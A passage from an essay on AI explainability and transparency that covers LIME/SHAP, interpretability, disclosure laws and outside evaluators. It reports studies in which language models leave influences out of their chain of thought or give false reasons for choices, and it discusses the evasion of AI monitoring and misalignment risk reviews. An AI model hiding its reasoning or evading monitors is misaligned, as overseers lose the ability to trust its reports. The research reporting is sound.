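LIME and SHAP, the post hoc tools that Baker and Xiang praised, explain a model's decision without opening the model. To explain one refusal, LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the application and gets the model's score for each. It then fits a much simpler model to those scores, one that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Copies that are closer to the real application count for more. If *f* is the bank's model, *g* the simple one and π(*z*) the importance of copy *z*, LIME looks for the *g* that makes

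Σ π(*z*) (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))²

as small as possible while using only a few inputs. The weights in *g* are the explanation.

These weights describe the model only for inputs close to one person's. Suppose the bank gives each applicant *f*(*x*) = *x*² points, where *x* is the number of years she has spent in her current job. Two applicants ask how much their time in the job counted.

| | First applicant | Second applicant |
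|---|---|---|
| Years in the job | 1 | 3 |
| Points | 1 | 9 |
| Points with 0.1 years less | 0.81 | 8.41 |
| Points with 0.1 years more | 1.21 | 9.61 |
| Weight (points per extra year) | 2 | 6 |

The bank applied the same rule to both applicants, but time in the job has three times as much weight in one explanation as in the other. Each weight is accurate for small changes. But if the first applicant treats her weight as the bank's rule, she will expect two more years in the job to bring her to 5 points, but they would actually bring her to 9.

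Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, explain this geometrically. A straight line can touch a curve at one point but can't follow it everywhere. They call such an explanation a rationalisation of one person's result, and would rather ask whether the decision was justified. "Rationalisation" seems harsh for the first applicant's weight, which correctly describes how the bank would treat someone very like her. The word fits better when the weight depends on a setting that she never sees. If the rule were *x*³, copies a tenth of a year away from her would give a weight of about 3, and copies a whole year away would give 4. Someone has to choose this distance, because the model doesn't determine it.

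### Sharing out the fare

SHAP uses a method from game theory for dividing a joint cost or gain fairly. Babic and colleagues explain it with a shared taxi. Alice has a better passenger rating than Bob. If she books, the ride costs $10 and adding Bob costs another $10. If he books, it costs $15 and adding her costs $5. Each person's share is the average of the cost they add in the two cases, which is $7.50 for Alice and $12.50 for Bob.

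SHAP divides a model's score among its inputs. It adds the inputs one at a time, measures how much each changes the score and averages each input's changes over all possible orders. Twenty inputs can be ordered in more than two billion billion ways, so SHAP usually estimates the average.

SHAP estimates how much each input contributed to a model's score by leaving inputs out, but the model needs a value for every input, so SHAP fills the gaps with values from other people. The result depends on who those people are. A refused applicant's income may seem to matter a lot if the values come from successful applicants, but hardly at all if they come from everyone who applied. Filling the gaps this way can also produce impossible combinations, such as a 23-year-old with 30 years of work experience.

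Dylan Slack and colleagues showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020) that a dishonest company could hide a model's bias from explanation tools. They built a system that guessed whether each input described a real person or one that an explanation tool had made up. It judged the real people by race and the invented ones by a harmless feature, so the explanations described the harmless rule. They tested it on several datasets, including one of COMPAS defendants, and found LIME easier to fool than SHAP. An auditor who compared how the system treated real Black and white defendants would have caught the bias. The study is a good reason not to accept a post hoc explanation from a company under investigation as evidence that its model is fair, though it doesn't show that companies deceive auditors this way.

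A bank can avoid this problem by using a model simple enough to read. The rule "twice income minus three times debt" is its own explanation, and it is the same for every applicant. Babic and colleagues favour such models for critical decisions, but point out that for images, free text or long medical records, nobody may be able to find a simple model that works as well. This is a weaker reason to use a complex model for loan applications, which are mostly short lists of numbers.

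### The hint in the question

Language models can describe their own reasoning in words, but those descriptions can leave out things that influenced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had presumably influenced it, so a faithful chain of thought would mention the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. The chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so the models weren't omitting it for brevity.

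In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran a similar test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download. All the hints pointed to wrong answers, and the models switched to those answers 10,276 times. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as judge, classified the reasoning as acknowledging the hint in 69.7 per cent of these cases. Young also used a second method that searched for keywords and sent unclear cases to a panel of three other models. The results for six of the models show how much the choice of judge matters.

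| Model | Acknowledged the hint, according to Sonnet 4 | According to keywords and panel | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.6% | +7.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 94.7% | +9.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 94.8% | +20.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 98.9% | +30.6 |
| QwQ-32B | 56.3% | 66.5% | +10.2 |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 37.1% | −2.6 |

Qwen3.5-27B's score is either mediocre or nearly perfect, depending on the method. DeepSeek-R1 scored almost twice as well in Young's test as in Anthropic's, probably in part because Young's hints were more explicit. These percentages therefore don't measure a fixed property of a model, and the rise from 25 or 39 per cent to 70 shouldn't be read as progress.

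Models acknowledged some kinds of hint more often than others. They did so 79.4 per cent of the time when the hint was presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, 53.9 per cent when it was attributed to a professor, and 35.5 per cent when it was presented as the model's own previous answer. Perhaps models mention a stolen answer key because it is so obviously strange. If so, the influences they leave out are likely to be ordinary ones, which readers are also least likely to suspect.

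Which text people see also matters. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) searched for keywords in 10,506 cases where a hint had changed the answer. The model mentioned the hint in its chain of thought but not in its answer in 55.4 per cent of cases, in both in 32.4 per cent, and in neither in 11.8 per cent. These figures are rough, because a keyword can appear without the model admitting that the hint made a difference. Still, an investigator with the full record can learn much more than a customer who reads only the final reply.

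AI models also fail to mention what influenced them in settings more realistic than an exam question containing a hint. The résumé study by Karvonen and Marks found biased decisions whose reasoning never mentioned race or gender. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) edited the situations that GPT-5.5, o3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 faced, and compared the edits that changed their decisions with the reasons they gave. The models left out some factors that strongly affected their decisions and stressed others that had very little effect.

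Some stated reasons can also be shown to be false without an experiment. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, had small open models answer questions by choosing between short profiles of films or people. The models then named a candidate they had ruled out and stated what its profile lacked. In about 32 per cent of the specific claims, the profile contained what the model had called missing.

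When a complaint was true, Rastogi added the missing fact to the profile and asked again. In one group of models, this changed the choice more often than adding an irrelevant sentence of similar length. When only one of the two additions changed the choice, it was the missing fact about three and a half times as often as the irrelevant sentence. But the effect was not statistically significant in a second group of models, or when the first group chose between six profiles instead of four. So the stated reason seems to have mattered some of the time, but nobody could have told when by reading it. If a bank's model tells an applicant that her file has no proof of income, she should check the file before she looks for payslips.

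### Carrying the one

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes a more surprising mismatch, found by tracing how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 internally. One set of internal features estimated the sum. Another worked out only the last digit, using the fact that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9, write down the 5 and carry the one.

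The model had learned to add and had also learned how people explain addition, but nothing in its training made its explanation match its method, so it need not have been lying. The school method it described is a correct way to add 36 and 59, but the model didn't use it. A bank's model could similarly refuse a loan and give a sensible, lawful reason that had nothing to do with the refusal.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found no sign that two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, knew anything about themselves that outsiders didn't. The researchers trained each model to predict how changes to a prompt would alter its own behaviour, and trained the other model on the same information about it. The other model predicted just as well. Training made the models substantially better at predicting themselves, including on kinds of prompt they hadn't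 practised on, but they appeared to be learning from the evidence as any outsider could. These results suggest that a model's account of itself deserves about as much weight as another model's account of it.

Written reasoning may also become less complete. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that better pretraining and some design changes improve a model's ability to solve problems without writing out its reasoning, and predicts that chains of thought will become harder to monitor as models grow more capable. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Such a model's chain of thought might be entirely true but still omit the decisive step.

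### What a neuron does

If neither an outside approximation nor the model's own words can be relied on, the remaining option is to study the model's internal workings directly. A language model contains millions of neurons, each of which computes a number from the text so far that influences the output. For years most researchers thought that individual neurons could not be interpreted, because many seemed to respond to unrelated things. The most famous example, a neuron in an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers therefore trained a second model, called a sparse autoencoder, to represent the neurons' activity as a longer list of features that were easier to interpret. This method shares a problem with LIME, because the researcher is again studying an approximation of the model.

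Research in 2026 seriously challenged this view. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's behaviour could be traced to about as few neurons as autoencoder features. In October Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons make sense when examined properly. Preliminary checks of the model Qwen3-32B treated each neuron's positive and negative activity as separate units. Roughly 90 per cent of these units had one main job, about 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. Many of the apparently unrelated jobs had a common origin. For example, a neuron that at first responded to the letters "iy" later responded to "diy" too, and eventually to "do it yourself".

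Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job. Cammarata and four colleagues at Goodfire have since tested parts of it more formally in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). They had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons. Using only a description, another model could predict with 95 per cent accuracy whether the neuron would respond to a passage. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the comparison was with random text, most of which has nothing to do with any given neuron. Tigges and colleagues also found some neurons that did have several roles.

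In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic examined both what activates neurons and what they add to the output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama 3.1 pushed the model towards the word "John", both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated tool's description of the neuron didn't mention John. They also found that a model usually recalls a fact through many neurons, but that most of these represent something related to that fact.

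This progress makes it easier to investigate questions such as whether a model represents an applicant's sex when the form omits it, but explaining a whole answer is still hard. In the forum post *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), inneratom-ai measured how many neurons 23 open models needed for each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total, and the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. Even if every neuron has a clear label, somebody still has to work out how thousands of them combined to produce a single loan refusal.

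### Why this answer and not another

Suppose an expert shows that a neuron for part-time work was active when the bank's model processed an application. This means the model detected the applicant's part-time hours, but the hours may not have affected the decision. To explain a contested decision, the expert also has to show that the hours affected the outcome.

Karvonen and colleagues tested whether current tools can do this. They first collected odd behaviours from language models and had an AI investigator look for the causes by editing the prompt. In one case, a user had asked the model Gemma-3-27B to explain a program containing a function called randomNum(max, min). Gemma's explanation gave the output range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. This mistake appeared in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only one of 30 after the investigator renamed the two parameters "a" and "b".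 Gemma had relied on the range suggested by the parameter names instead of the arithmetic.

Karvonen and colleagues then gave another AI system the original conversations and asked which edits would change the behaviour. Sometimes it also had one of three tools for reading the model's activations, including a sparse autoencoder. None of the tools improved predictions for either model studied, and the result was the same with predictors from three companies. The tools usually picked up both the factor and the behaviour but not the connection between them. When an edit did change the behaviour, the tool that described activations in plain English stated the causal link only 0.6 per cent of the time.

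Similar tools have helped auditors find behaviours that researchers had planted in a model. Shone and Dunlap (2026) report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that individual neurons also help with this. According to Karvonen and colleagues, planted behaviours are easier to find than the causes of ordinary mistakes because they tend to show up as ideas unrelated to the conversation. The cause of an ordinary mistake is usually something in the prompt, which looks like everything else the model has read. Karvonen and colleagues' test didn't cover the new neuron methods. It also let the tools read a model's activations but not change them, although researchers often establish causes by making such changes.

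The people who build these tools have lowered their ambitions somewhat. In December 2025 Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced a shift from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to solving particular safety problems. Lindsey describes a similar change at Anthropic, whose team now prioritises work such as finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour.

For the refused applicant, then, the most trustworthy explanation would probably come from rerunning the bank's model with different facts. Each of the investigations by Karvonen and colleagues cost about one or two dollars. Such an experiment can miss a factor that nobody thought to vary, and it doesn't reveal why training produced a model that responds to a given factor. It also requires the bank's record of the decision, without which nobody can check the explanation.

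### Explanations and their readers

A faithful explanation is useful only if people do better with it than without it. In a trial published in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 American hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with breathing trouble, sometimes with help from an AI model. Some clinicians also saw a heat map of the parts of the chest X-ray that the model relied on. Some of the models were deliberately biased, including one that diagnosed pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over.

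| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy, from 73.0% without AI |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points |
| Ordinary model with explanation | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanation | −9.1 points |

Clinicians should have been able to tell from the heat maps that the models were biased, because the maps highlighted parts of the image that had no bearing on the diagnosis. With the heat maps, clinicians regained about 2 of the 11 points they had lost, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

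Using a simple model doesn't guarantee that people will notice its mistakes either. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran experiments in which 3,800 people estimated flat prices with help from a model. People who could see a short formula predicted the model's output better, but they were worse at correcting it when it priced an unusual flat badly, apparently because they had too much information to attend to.

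A fluent explanation can also be convincing when it is wrong. Chenglei Si and colleagues (2024) had 80 people check factual claims using either a search engine or a language model's explanations. The people with explanations were faster and about as accurate, but they relied too much on explanations that were wrong. Giving people arguments for both sides reduced this problem, but did not make them significantly more accurate than people using the search engine. Karvonen and colleagues found something similar with AI readers. They trained models to explain their own behaviour and had other models use the explanations to make predictions. The explanations improved the predictions of weak models but worsened those of strong ones, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often false.

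Explanations do sometimes help people catch errors. In five experiments by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), 731 people tried to solve mazes with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. How often they accepted a wrong answer depended on how hard the maze was, how easy the explanation was to follow and how much money was at stake. People seem to check an explanation when checking takes less effort than solving the problem themselves and the result matters to them.

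By that standard, the bank's best explanation is a plain fact that an applicant can check quickly, such as the income it had on file. Herbert, the personnel manager, would find it much harder to check a chart of the weights behind April's result. He would have to compare her with other candidates, and if he had time for that, he might not need the chart.

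## Does disclosure lead anyone to act?

Herbert looks at an explanation because he has a decision to make, but most of what organisations disclose about their AI systems is addressed to nobody in particular. They post it on a website, and whoever required it hopes this will make them behave better. For that to happen, the organisation must publish the information, someone able to judge it must read it, that reader must have the power to demand an answer, and a bad answer must have consequences. If each step worked 70% of the time, independently of the others, all four would work together about a quarter of the time.

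People have long trusted that disclosure leads to action. In the 1790s the philosopher Jeremy Bentham thought it indisputable that "the more strictly we are watched, the better we behave". Ananny and Crawford (2018) quote him in *Seeing without knowing*, where they trace the history of the idea that seeing a system is enough to govern it and list ten reasons to doubt that idea.

### Where the chain breaks

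Several of their reasons concern the first two steps. An organisation can bury an important page among thousands of others, as when a company answers a request for its records with hundreds of reams of paper. It can also publish an accurate description of its software and then change the software. Even when a description is clear and current, members of the public must find it, interpret it and compare it with others, and few have the time or training.

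Disclosure can fail to lead to action even when everyone has read the document. Publicity works by shaming organisations, and some have little to fear from shame. Ananny and Crawford give the example of data brokers, which trade in personal information and have so far survived calls to be more open. If bad conduct continues after everyone knows about it, people may become more cynical.

"Seeing without Knowing", by Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, concludes that people should look across a system, at the staff, institutions and software that work together, instead of only inside the software. The Tempe crash partly supports this conclusion. The NTSB traced the crash in part to Uber's staffing decisions, but it also had to look inside the software.

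Kemper and Kolkman (2019) argue in *Transparent to whom?* that holding an algorithm to account requires a *critical audience*, meaning people who are informed enough to question it and willing to do so. Their best example is the 2050 Calculator, a British government model of energy use and emissions that anyone could inspect. Its developers noticed that very few people looked at the documentation. They also felt that people challenged the results less once the model was open, apparently because openness made it seem trustworthy.

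Expert readers can overlook things too. The US Congressional Budget Office was well qualified to review Pensim2, a British pensions model, because it used a model of the same type. Kemper and Kolkman thought the office was unlikely, for the same reason, to question whether that type of model was the right one. One of Pensim2's developers told Kolkman he had no idea where some of its parameters had come from.

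These are developers' impressions, and nobody measured how much less people questioned the open model. A small audience may also be enough to catch errors, since a single reader, Barenstein, found the mistake in ProPublica's COMPAS figures.

Defenders of transparency can rightly say that these are objections to mere openness. But laws mostly require openness, because an official can check whether a company has posted a document much more easily than whether anyone understood it.

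### Eighteen audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, is a good test because it was among the first laws to require employers to publish bias audits. An employer that uses certain automated tools to choose between candidates must have an independent auditor compare the results by sex and ethnicity every year. The employer must post a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

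For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for these documents from 391 employers. The students found 18 audits and 13 notices.

The other 373 employers may not have broken the law, which covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the city's rules, a tool does this if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule a person's conclusion. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool meets that definition. An employer may post nothing because it believes its managers make the decisions, because it uses no such software or because it ignores the law. Wright and colleagues called this "null compliance", because an outsider can't tell which reason applies.

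The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, could have found out, but it mostly waited for complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported that the department had received two complaints in two years. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, three-quarters of the calls never reached the department. The department had also checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

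The small number of complaints is unsurprising. Enforcement depended on the disclosure it was supposed to secure, because a candidate who doesn't know that software judged her can't report the employer for failing to tell her.

The consequences were also weak. Local Law 144 allows fines of up to $1,500 per violation, and each day counts separately, so fines could add up if the city imposed them. But an employer that publishes a damning audit has complied with the law and may keep using the tool. Other laws forbid discrimination, and a rejected candidate could use the audit as evidence in a lawsuit, which gives an employer with bad results a reason to decide that Local Law 144 doesn't cover its tool.

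Bias audits may still be useful. An employer may have read its own audit and quietly replaced the software, which a search of its website wouldn't reveal. But New York had no way to learn which employers should have published audits, and no official tried to find out.

### A register of 409 systems

A government can avoid part of this problem by publishing the list itself. In November 2025 Canada released its first federal AI register, which describes 409 systems. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analyses every entry. About 86 per cent of the systems are for government employees rather than the public. Many of them search, summarise or translate documents. About 44 per cent were still in development.

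The register covers 42 of the more than 200 federal departments and agencies, though some of the rest may have nothing to list. Its entries give details such as a system's purpose, developer, users and capabilities. About a quarter of the entries don't specify what data the system uses. Few have information on how the department trains staff to interpret the output, and many include nothing about mistakes or uncertainty.

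These omissions matter most for systems that affect people outside government. The border agency's Fuzzy Search flags high-risk travellers and goods, and draws on 28 banks of personal information, more than any other system in the register. Its entry contains almost nothing about how officers review the flags. A traveller who is searched can't learn from the entry whether the flag made the search mandatory or an officer considered the flag and decided to search her.

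Das and colleagues also looked for Chinook, which the immigration department uses to process applications for visas, study permits and work permits. They found no entry under that name and couldn't tell whether the department had left it out or listed it under another name. The department has maintained that Chinook doesn't use AI, which may be why they found no entry, but that distinction matters little to an applicant who wants to know how a computer affected her case.

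Overall, Das and colleagues complain that the register presents AI as reliable tools instead of as decisions that people could contest. That seems right about the border agency, but a little unfair to the register as a whole. The government's stated aims included helping departments avoid duplicating one another's work, and a list of names, developers and capabilities serves that purpose well. Das and colleagues studied the entries, not their readers, so they can't show how much anyone has used the register.

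They are the kind of critical audience that Kemper and Kolkman wanted. They could notice that Chinook was missing only because the register existed. A journalist who reads that one border system uses 28 banks of personal information knows what to ask about next. The register can prompt useful questions like this, provided that someone has a right to the answers. Canada requires departments to assess the impact of automated decision systems and publish the results, which could supply some of those answers. But Das and colleagues cite an earlier count of 303 government tools in which only 4 per cent had a public assessment.

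### Scoring the companies

Since 2023 a group of academics has put a different kind of pressure on companies that make large AI models. Their Foundation Model Transparency Index counts how many of 100 specified things each company discloses. The average score rose from 37 in the first edition to 58 in the second, in May 2024, then fell to 40 in the third, in December 2025. In that edition IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used and what happened once people were using their models.

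The average fell partly because the academics had changed the questions and added companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, so the averages aren't strictly comparable. Still, nothing in the results suggests that scoring companies had made them habitually open. The academics suggested that large American developers in the middle of the ranking had done well enough to avoid embarrassment and had no incentive to do better.

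The index also measures only disclosure, the first step in the chain. A company earns the point for disclosing something whether the news is good or bad, and whether or not anyone uses it.

Publicity has sometimes led companies to act without legal compulsion. After the Gender Shades audit, Microsoft nearly closed the accuracy gaps between groups in its gender classification service. The audit had exposed a simple fault in a named product, which Microsoft could fix without changing its business. A company is much less likely to be ashamed of a transparency score of 40, particularly when a competitor has scored 14.

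### Readers with a staff badge

If publishing the evidence fails because too few readers can understand it, companies could show it to experts instead. Experts would understand more of it and could also see material that isn't safe to publish.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report assesses whether the company's models might cause a catastrophe. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post written for security specialists, put the public version at 186 pages and identified the main changes within a day. One was that Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low". The report did reach readers who could analyse it, but they had only the public version, from which Anthropic had removed sensitive passages.

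Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, of the evaluator METR, read the internal version of the report. In their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), they agreed on balance that the risk as of July had been low. They thought this was mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

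They also reported that examples withheld from the public had led them to think Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outsider who read all 186 pages carefully and believed them could therefore still have overestimated the monitoring. Because METR had seen the examples, it could tell the public that the missing evidence was unfavorable without revealing its contents.

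This review was fairly light and relied on the report alone. Experts can learn more by running their own tests. According to METR's *Updates*, one of its staff spent three weeks in early 2026 trying to defeat part of Anthropic's internal monitoring, and in the autumn another did the same at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research. Both tests found vulnerabilities that were new to the companies or to the evaluators, and a member of the public could not have run either one.

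### Who holds the red pen

Both companies have since given evaluators more access. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff the kind of access employees have. They received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explained that the company couldn't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people and some, such as training details, was commercially sensitive. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

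The terms differ mainly in how much control the company keeps over what the evaluators publish.

| Arrangement | What the evaluators see | What the company may do to their report |
|---|---|---|
| METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report | The internal version of the report | Redact or veto it |
| METR's six staff at Anthropic | Much of what an employee can see | Require narrow redactions, but not veto it |
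| The four assessors at OpenAI | Whatever falls within each one's agreed scope | Redact confidential information and request a delay |

The absence of a veto is a real gain, and it made the headline when Boero reported the news in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). But the formal terms are a poor guide to how much the public learns. Anthropic could have suppressed the October review, but it removed nothing. In November METR published a much deeper study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Evaluators who see more confidential information write reports containing more that a company may want to cut, and Anthropic could redact anything non-public from this one. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company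 said it aimed to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether its own findings depended on them, and it listed the important kinds of evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. It could also share its main conclusions freely. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR concluded that the risk of catastrophe had been low but that Anthropic's models had plausibly already crossed one of the company's early warning thresholds. This is useful for legislators to know, but they have to take it largely on trust, and METR acknowledged that much of the hidden evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

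Outsiders would have better grounds for believing two of OpenAI's four assessors if the two examined the same question separately and agreed than if each had a topic to itself. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, said access matters, but so do evaluators' expertise and tests that others can repeat.

### What the evaluators can make anyone do

Giving experts access means that someone can understand what is disclosed, but it doesn't automatically give them the power to demand an answer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that the evaluator METR has too few staff and is too close to Anthropic, which can take away any authority METR has. A bank can't ask its supervisors to leave, and the agency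 that sends them can punish the bank.

METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, which gives the objection about closeness some support. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people she was auditing would normally have to withdraw. The October review suggests that these ties don't stop METR from criticising Anthropic plainly. But outsiders can't see the criticisms an evaluator decides not to make, and METR admitted after the Hugging Face investigation that wanting to be invited back had affected some of its drafting. Staffing may be the easiest of the three problems to fix, since METR announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months.

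Authority to act is harder to secure. METR can get results by persuasion, and seems to have done so with Anthropic's February risk report. In a review published in May, METR (2026) found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion about the dangers of automated research. Anthropic prepared changes, and METR wrote a second review that took them into account, then published both reviews with a list of the differences. In this small case the whole chain from disclosure to action worked, because a competent reader objected and the company responded. But the result was a better argument in a report, and METR couldn't have made Anthropic stop using a model.

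An evaluator doesn't necessarily need the power to make a company follow its recommendations. The NTSB can't force a carmaker to follow its own, but the law gives it access that the carmaker can't withdraw, and regulators and courts can act on the facts it finds. A government could do the same for AI evaluators by legally requiring companies to give them access and naming an authority that must respond to their findings. Under the present agreements, if Anthropic ended METR's access, METR's strongest response would be to say so publicly, and the effect would depend on whether customers, investors or legislators cared.

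## Could AI ethics rest on something other than transparency?

If so much disclosure leads nobody to act, perhaps AI ethics should rest on something else. Some writers would rather have proof that a system works, or good reasons for its decisions. Others would settle for a guarantee that it followed its own rules. Each of these is an alternative to transparency only if people can have it without the information transparency would have provided, so the question for each is what someone would still have to disclose.

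### Is explicability a principle at all?

The AI4People committee listed explicability as a principle beside doing good, avoiding harm, respecting autonomy and being just. In 2022 critics objected that it doesn't belong there, because people want explanations only for the sake of the other four. If a patient is entitled to know how a system reached her diagnosis, respect for her autonomy is already enough to justify telling her. If nobody can check a system for bias, justice already counts against using it. And if a city times its traffic lights with a program that nobody can explain, but which harms no one and treats no one unfairly, the lack of an explanation does not seem to be reason enough to switch it off. The critics conceded, however, that people may need some understanding of a system to tell that it is harmless.

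A defender of the principle replied in 2023 that this objection is mistaken about what justifies a principle. The original four come from a 1979 textbook of medical ethics by Tom Beauchamp and James Childress. On an early reading of that book, its principles are mid-level, meaning that people with different moral theories can all accept them and that they are specific enough to guide a doctor. A principle at that level can be about other principles. In 2005, Joseph DeMarco had proposed one under which doctors should look for ways to stop the four from conflicting instead of just choosing which to break.

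This is a reasonable account of how a subordinate demand can still be a principle. But the two sides disagree less than they seem to, since both value explicability for what it helps people achieve. The defender's weakest claim is that knowingly using a tool one can't understand is reckless under every plausible moral theory. Doctors use such a tool whenever they prescribe lithium, because nobody is sure how it steadies a patient's mood.

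Cheon treats explicability as a duty that weightier duties can override, which is how bioethicists usually treat the other four principles. Cheon adds that overriding it is legitimate only if the people affected accept the trade-off. They can't accept a trade-off they don't know about, so a hospital that chose an inexplicable system for its accuracy would still have to tell patients about the choice and how much accuracy it gained.

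### Testing what nobody can explain

The philosopher Alex London, whose view Cheon disputes, thinks medicine shows why tested reliability should come before explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked. They have also done a lot of harm by acting on convincing explanations. Surgeons used to remove far more tissue than necessary from women with breast cancer because their theory of the disease predicted that this would stop it returning, and only clinical trials changed their minds. In another trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, but stopped early because more of them were getting cancer and dying than in the comparison group.

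Suppose one diagnostic system catches 95 of every 100 cancers and a simpler one, whose reasoning doctors can follow, catches 90. A hospital that picks the simpler system misses five more cancers in every hundred. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice". Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, reply that designers have a reason to build interpretable systems because clinicians may prefer them, and an accurate system helps nobody if doctors ignore it. That's true, but a trial can account for this by measuring how patients fare when their doctors have the system, rather than how often the system is right.

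A harder case for London comes from the 1990s, when researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat those at lowest risk at home. In the data, patients with asthma were less likely to die than others because hospitals tended to put them straight into intensive care.

Suppose 5 in 100 asthma patients die with intensive care and 20 in 100 would die without it, while 10 in 100 other patients die. A model that ranks asthma patients as lower risk than the others matches past outcomes, and testing it on more records from the same hospitals would only confirm that ranking. But if a hospital relied on the model to send asthma patients home, 15 more in every 100 of them would die.

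London answers that the model predicts well who will die under existing care, but the hospital would be using it to answer a different question. He argues that hospitals should use a system only for the exact task somebody has tested, preferably in a trial against ordinary care. That seems right, but somebody has to notice that the tasks differ before patients go home. The researchers noticed because one of their models consisted of readable rules, including one that asthma lowered the risk. The explanation therefore gave an early warning with little effort. But a doctor could have raised the same doubt without seeing any model, just by knowing that the data came from patients who had already been treated.

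Relying on tests therefore requires knowing what the task was, who the patients were, how hospitals had treated them, how often the system failed for each group, and whether the version on sale is the one that was tested. Most patients never read any of this, but the regulator still has to see the evidence. Babic and colleagues point out that people trust a drug largely because they trust the regulator that approved it, and would stop trusting the drug if they thought the regulator didn't care about safety.

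Cheon objects that reliability isn't the same as trustworthiness. A trustworthy person is competent and also treats other people's reliance on her as a reason to act well. A machine can't do the second part, so people are really trusting or distrusting the designers, operators and regulators around it. Cheon accepts that pills need no explanation if they are safe and effective and people know when to take them. But someone applying for parole also expects the process to be fair, and a good overall success rate doesn't establish that. The objection shows that a single accuracy figure is too little information, but not that only an explanation could supply the rest. Comparing how a system treats different groups can also reveal much of the unfairness Cheon has in mind.

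### Robbins's catch-22

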